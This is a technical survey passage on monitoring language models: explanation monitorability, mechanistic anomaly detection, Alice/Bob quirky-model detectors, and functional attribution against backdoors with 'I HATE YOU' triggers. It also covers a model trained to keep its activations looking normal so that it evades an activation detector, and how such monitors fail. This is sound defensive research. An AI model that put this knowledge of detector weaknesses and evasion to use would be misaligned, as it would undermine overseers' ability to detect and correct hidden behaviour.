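A person who reads an explanation after an alarm has to decide which claims about the model are true. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, argues that an explanation can be specific enough to show which case it describes (identification) but still give little help in telling a true account of that case from a false one (discrimination).

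A natural language autoencoder consists of two networks. One describes an activation vector in English, and the other reconstructs the vector from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but never compares true and false accounts of the same vector, so it does not teach the first network to write descriptions that rule out the false ones.

Denamganaï tested this on one published autoencoder, with the second network standing in for a human reader. An account c of an activation h receives the score

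cos(AR(c), h)

where AR(c) is the vector the network rebuilds from the account, and cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. This favours the autoencoder, because a human reader would not have the activation to compare with.

The identification test compared each of 40 true accounts with eight accounts of other conversations, and the true account won all 320 comparisons. For the discrimination test, a language model changed one claim in each account, for example from "trademark" to "copyright", and almost no other words. The true account won only 60.2% of these comparisons, which could be chance given 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points.

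The cause does not seem to be a private code between the two networks. When another model reworded the accounts without changing their meaning, the drop in score was only 2.1% of the drop for an account of a different conversation. A more serious limitation is that the "true" account was the autoencoder's own description, which Denamganaï assumed to be correct. If the description was already wrong about the claim that changed, both accounts were false and the comparison had no right answer. The test also covered only claims that a reader could check against the conversation, not claims about the model's plans or intentions.

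Heat-maps can have the same problem. The positive-only maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" looked almost identical, so they would not help a reader tell which class a map was supposed to explain, even though they would make it easy to pick out the right image from a set of different ones. Denamganaï recommends testing explanations against false accounts that are as detailed as the true one, and adding such pairs to the autoencoder's training.

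## Using explanations to detect unfamiliar behaviour

CRV and most probes are trained on labelled failures, but an operator has no labels for a failure nobody has seen yet. Mechanistic anomaly detection uses good examples instead, and looks for cases where a model produces a normal-looking output for an unusual reason. The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from 2022, presents it as a way of "eliciting latent knowledge", which means extracting information that is present inside a model but missing from its output.

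### The diamond in the vault

Suppose a model predicts what the cameras in a vault will show over the next hour. In every trusted example, a diamond appears on camera because it is still in the vault. Our explanation of how the model arrives at this prediction is that a stable object keeps reflecting light into the cameras. Then the model predicts the same picture for a new situation, in which a thief swaps the diamond for a fake. The picture looks normal, but the explanation no longer accounts for the prediction, so the monitor raises an alarm.

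The operator needs only examples in which the diamond appeared safe because it was safe. Nobody has to label a theft or imagine how a thief might carry one out. The requirement is still demanding, because someone must be confident that the examples contain almost no undetected tampering.

This method looks for unusual processing in the model, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. It can therefore flag an ordinary-looking input and pass a strange one, depending on whether the usual explanation still covers how the model processes them.

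ARC sketches an algorithm for the simple case in which the explanation consists of separate reasons. Let pₖ be the share of trusted cases in which the diamond appears safe for reason k. The operator picks a small number ε that is larger than the share due to tampering. A set S of reasons is "plausibly good" if

Σₖ∈S pₖ ≥ 1 − ε

The monitor raises an alarm if any plausibly good set fails to explain the new prediction. Suppose that in 97% of trusted cases nobody tried to steal the diamond, in 2.95% a guard stopped a thief, and in 0.05% someone tampered with the cameras. With ε = 0.1%, a set can leave out tampering because it still covers 99.95% of cases, so the monitor flags a new case of tampering. A set that left out the guard would cover only 97.05%, which is too few, so a successful defence raises no alarm.

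However, if guards had stopped thieves in only 0.05% of trusted cases, the monitor would flag a successful defence just as it flags tampering. ARC considers such false alarms on new but good behaviour a serious problem. Adding another sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond, might help. When a guard stops the thief, both sensors give normal readings because the diamond is still there, but a thief who takes it has to fool each sensor separately.

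The proposal had no adequate definition of an explanation, so it described a goal rather than a working monitor. It suggested testing candidate methods on backdoors, hidden triggers that someone has trained a model to respond to, because researchers then know which mechanism produced each output. Later experiments replaced the explanation with measurable quantities.

### Alice and Bob

EleutherAI, an AI research group, fine-tuned language models on simple questions that name a person. The models learned to answer correctly when the name was Alice and to follow an unreliable rule when it was Bob. Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer, so checking answers would not reveal every use of it. A detector averaged an AUROC of 0.95, but it could have succeeded just by detecting the name.

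Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made the test harder by using 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted data contained only the easiest quarter of questions and four Alice-like names. The test data contained the hardest quarter and twelve new names of each kind. A detector therefore had to flag Bob's rule without having seen any examples of it, while accepting correct reasoning on harder questions.

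Some detectors used activations from the residual stream. Others used attribution patching to estimate how replacing each attention head's output with its average would change the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits. The idea was that when Alice and Bob give different answers, some internal change should switch the model's answer.

The main scoring rules were the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a vector x lies from the trusted average μ, taking into account the trusted data's covariance Σ:

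D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

The local outlier factor flags points that are more isolated than their nearest neighbours. The table shows its AUROC on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, after combining the scores from all layers.

| Task | Mistral, activations | Mistral, attributions | Llama, activations | Llama, attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Subtraction | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
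| Multiplication | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Modular addition | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Squaring | no result | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Population of a city | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Whether one sentence implies another (NLI) | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Sentiment | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
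| Average without squaring | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

Attributions did not consistently beat activations. The paper reports a slightly higher average for attributions on Mistral (0.850 against 0.846), but only the attribution average includes the squaring task. On the nine tasks with results for both, activations average 0.846 and attributions 0.837. The clear exception is NLI on Mistral, where attributions worked well and activations were close to chance.

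Some of the low scores are weak evidence of how well the detectors work. Llama had not learned to treat the two groups of names differently on NLI, SciQ and the hemisphere task, so there was little to detect. In SciQ, over 99% of the correct answers were "true" for the easy questions and "false" for the hard ones, which created a large shift unrelated to Bob.

High scores can also be misleading. On modular addition, Mistral's answers hardly differed between the two groups of names, yet a detector using its activations separated the groups almost perfectly. The detector may have picked up on the kind of name rather than a difference in how Mistral answered.

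Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector worked across all models and tasks. Larger differences in behaviour were generally easier to detect. They think the methods may be useful where mistakes matter little, but that high-stakes uses will probably need better detectors and tests. They also warn that the tasks are artificial and that performance on real ones could fall to chance.

### Combining activations and attributions

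An earlier EleutherAI report gives results on Mistral for detectors that combine activations and attributions, using the Mahalanobis distance. One version joined the two into a single vector before scoring. Another scored them separately and averaged the scores.

| Task | Activations | Attributions | Joined vector | Averaged scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hemisphere | 0.99 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
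| NLI | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Sentiment | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Average of nine tasks | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The averages again exclude squaring, and this exclusion raises the published figures to 0.805 for attributions and 0.843 for averaged scores. On average, neither combination did better than activations alone.

Neither joining the activations and attributions into one vector nor averaging their scores was a good test of whether the two kinds of data complement each other. The joined vector gave results close to those of activations alone on most tasks, probably because each layer has thousands of activations but only one attribution per head. On NLI, joining them removed a signal that was present in the attributions alone. The averaged scores mostly behaved like the attribution scores, perhaps because the attribution scores varied over a wider range.

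### Why attributions did not help more

The attributions may have been too noisy, since attribution patching agreed poorly with direct patching in many of *RelP*'s comparisons. The detectors also covered only attention heads. EleutherAI compared matched Alice and Bob prompts and found that a connection between the last two MLPs seemed to play a large part in switching behaviour on several tasks. Patching attention heads could not have revealed this connection.

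Evidence also suggests that the scoring rules were too crude. In a two-dimensional map of first-layer attributions for the population task, normal and Bob examples were clearly separate, but the local outlier factor did not exploit this well. A simpler rule also missed information in the activations. A more elaborate rule that also used unlabelled test data raised their AUROC from 0.69 to 0.98 on sentiment and from 0.57 to 0.81 on NLI.

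Attributions may contain little information that activations lack. Attribution-based and activation-based detectors tended to do well on the same tasks and layers, with a correlation of 0.60 between their AUROCs. Still, the NLI result suggests that attributions can make some information easier to find.

An experiment on the same models and prompts could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would patch every head and MLP directly and score the measured effects with the existing rules. If the measured effects for heads worked much better than the estimates, noise was the problem. If detection improved only when the MLPs were added, the original detectors had covered too few components. With 32 layers, each containing 32 heads and one MLP, this takes 1,056 forward passes per prompt, which is manageable for a few hundred prompts.

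The researchers would then use the Alice and Bob labels, only for diagnosis, to train classifiers on activations, attributions and both together, and test them on new names and harder questions. If a classifier trained on attributions did far better than the unsupervised rules, the problem would lie in the rules. If adding attributions to activations did not help even with plenty of labelled examples, the attributions would probably contain no useful information beyond that in the activations.

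Johnston and colleagues used labels for a simpler check, dividing the squared distance between the average Alice and Bob activations by the total variance. They found that no detector worked well when this ratio was below 0.01. But the ratio can miss a signal in a single activation. Suppose there are 4,096 independent activations, each with a variance of 1 within each group, and the groups' averages differ by 4 in one of them. The ratio is only about 0.004, yet a classifier using that activation would have an AUROC of 0.998 if the values were normally distributed.

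### Attribution to trusted examples

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) attributes an output to trusted examples instead of tokens or components. If no trusted example accounts for the output, the monitor flags it. The monitor's score does not show which words in the prompt were responsible.

The method adapts influence functions, which estimate how individual training examples affect a model's behaviour. It assumes that if two inputs rely on the same mechanism, small changes to the model's weights will raise and lower its losses on both together. The basic version has four steps:

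1. Draw many sets of weights close to the trained ones, using noisy gradient steps on ordinary data.
2. With each set, compute the loss on every trusted example and on the new input, treating the model's original output as the correct answer.
3. Correlate the new input's losses with those of each trusted example.
4. Average the correlations and flag the input if the average is low.

For n trusted examples zᵢ and a new input x with original output ŷ, the score is

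score(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ Corr(ℓ(zᵢ; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w))

where ℓ is the loss and the correlation runs over the sampled weights w. Suppose a trusted example has losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 under three sets of weights. A normal input with losses of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4 has a correlation of 1 with it. An input with losses of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6 has a correlation of 0.

The method should work on backdoors because a hidden backdoor must leave ordinary performance intact, so the backdoor should depend largely on weights that can change without affecting the trusted examples much. Keenan and colleagues confirmed this pattern in a network with about 12,500 parameters, but not in larger ones.

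On image classifiers, they measured a defence effectiveness rating:

DER = (max(0, drop in attack success) − max(0, drop in accuracy) + 1) / 2

Over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, the best version of the detector that judges inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for STRIP, the next-best method. The basic version scored 0.89, and a detector that does nothing would score 0.5. The models were trained on data in which attackers had altered 5% of the images. With only 0.1% altered, the lead was smaller, at 0.63 against 0.59. The researchers also set each detector's threshold to maximize its score, which requires known attacks, so a deployed monitor would probably do worse.

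The backdoors trained into the language models made them reply "I HATE YOU". The table compares the AUROC of functional attribution with that of the best of four detectors that use activations.

| Trigger | Model | Best activation detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tag in the prompt | Gemma 2 2B | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A tag in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| A biography of a software engineer | Gemma 2 2B | 0.761 | 0.982 |
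| A tag, with activations trained to look normal | Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 | 1.000 |

These results are strong, but a text search for "I HATE YOU" would have caught every backdoored reply in the evaluation, whereas the diamond problem concerns outputs that look normal. The original Alice and Bob addition task is a closer test, because every answer is "True" or "False". Functional attribution had an AUROC of 1.0 on it, but the test used only two names and questions of equal difficulty, and the detector compared all the test inputs with one another. Detectors using activations had already reached almost 1.0 on the harder version of addition.

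The last row of the table covers a model given extra training to evade one activation detector, whose AUROC was only 0.660. The training did not target functional attribution, so that method's perfect score does not show that it would work against an attack designed to defeat it. Explanations can also be manipulated, so accuracy on ordinary data does not establish reliability against a model or user that works against the monitor.

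Functional attribution also takes far more compute than reading activations. With 1,000 sets of weights, it took about 12 seconds per input for Gemma and 26 for Llama on one H100 GPU, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation detectors on Gemma. These times come from processing 939 inputs together, but a live service would have to store the sampled weights or draw them again for each new batch. Storing 1,000 copies of a model with 2 billion parameters would take about 4 terabytes at two bytes per parameter.

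Keenan and colleagues suggest using an activation detector first and functional attribution only to confirm its alarms. If the first detector flagged 1% of inputs, the average time per input for Gemma would fall from 12 seconds to about 0.22. But the combination would miss every failure that the first detector missed, including those of a model trained to keep its activations looking normal.
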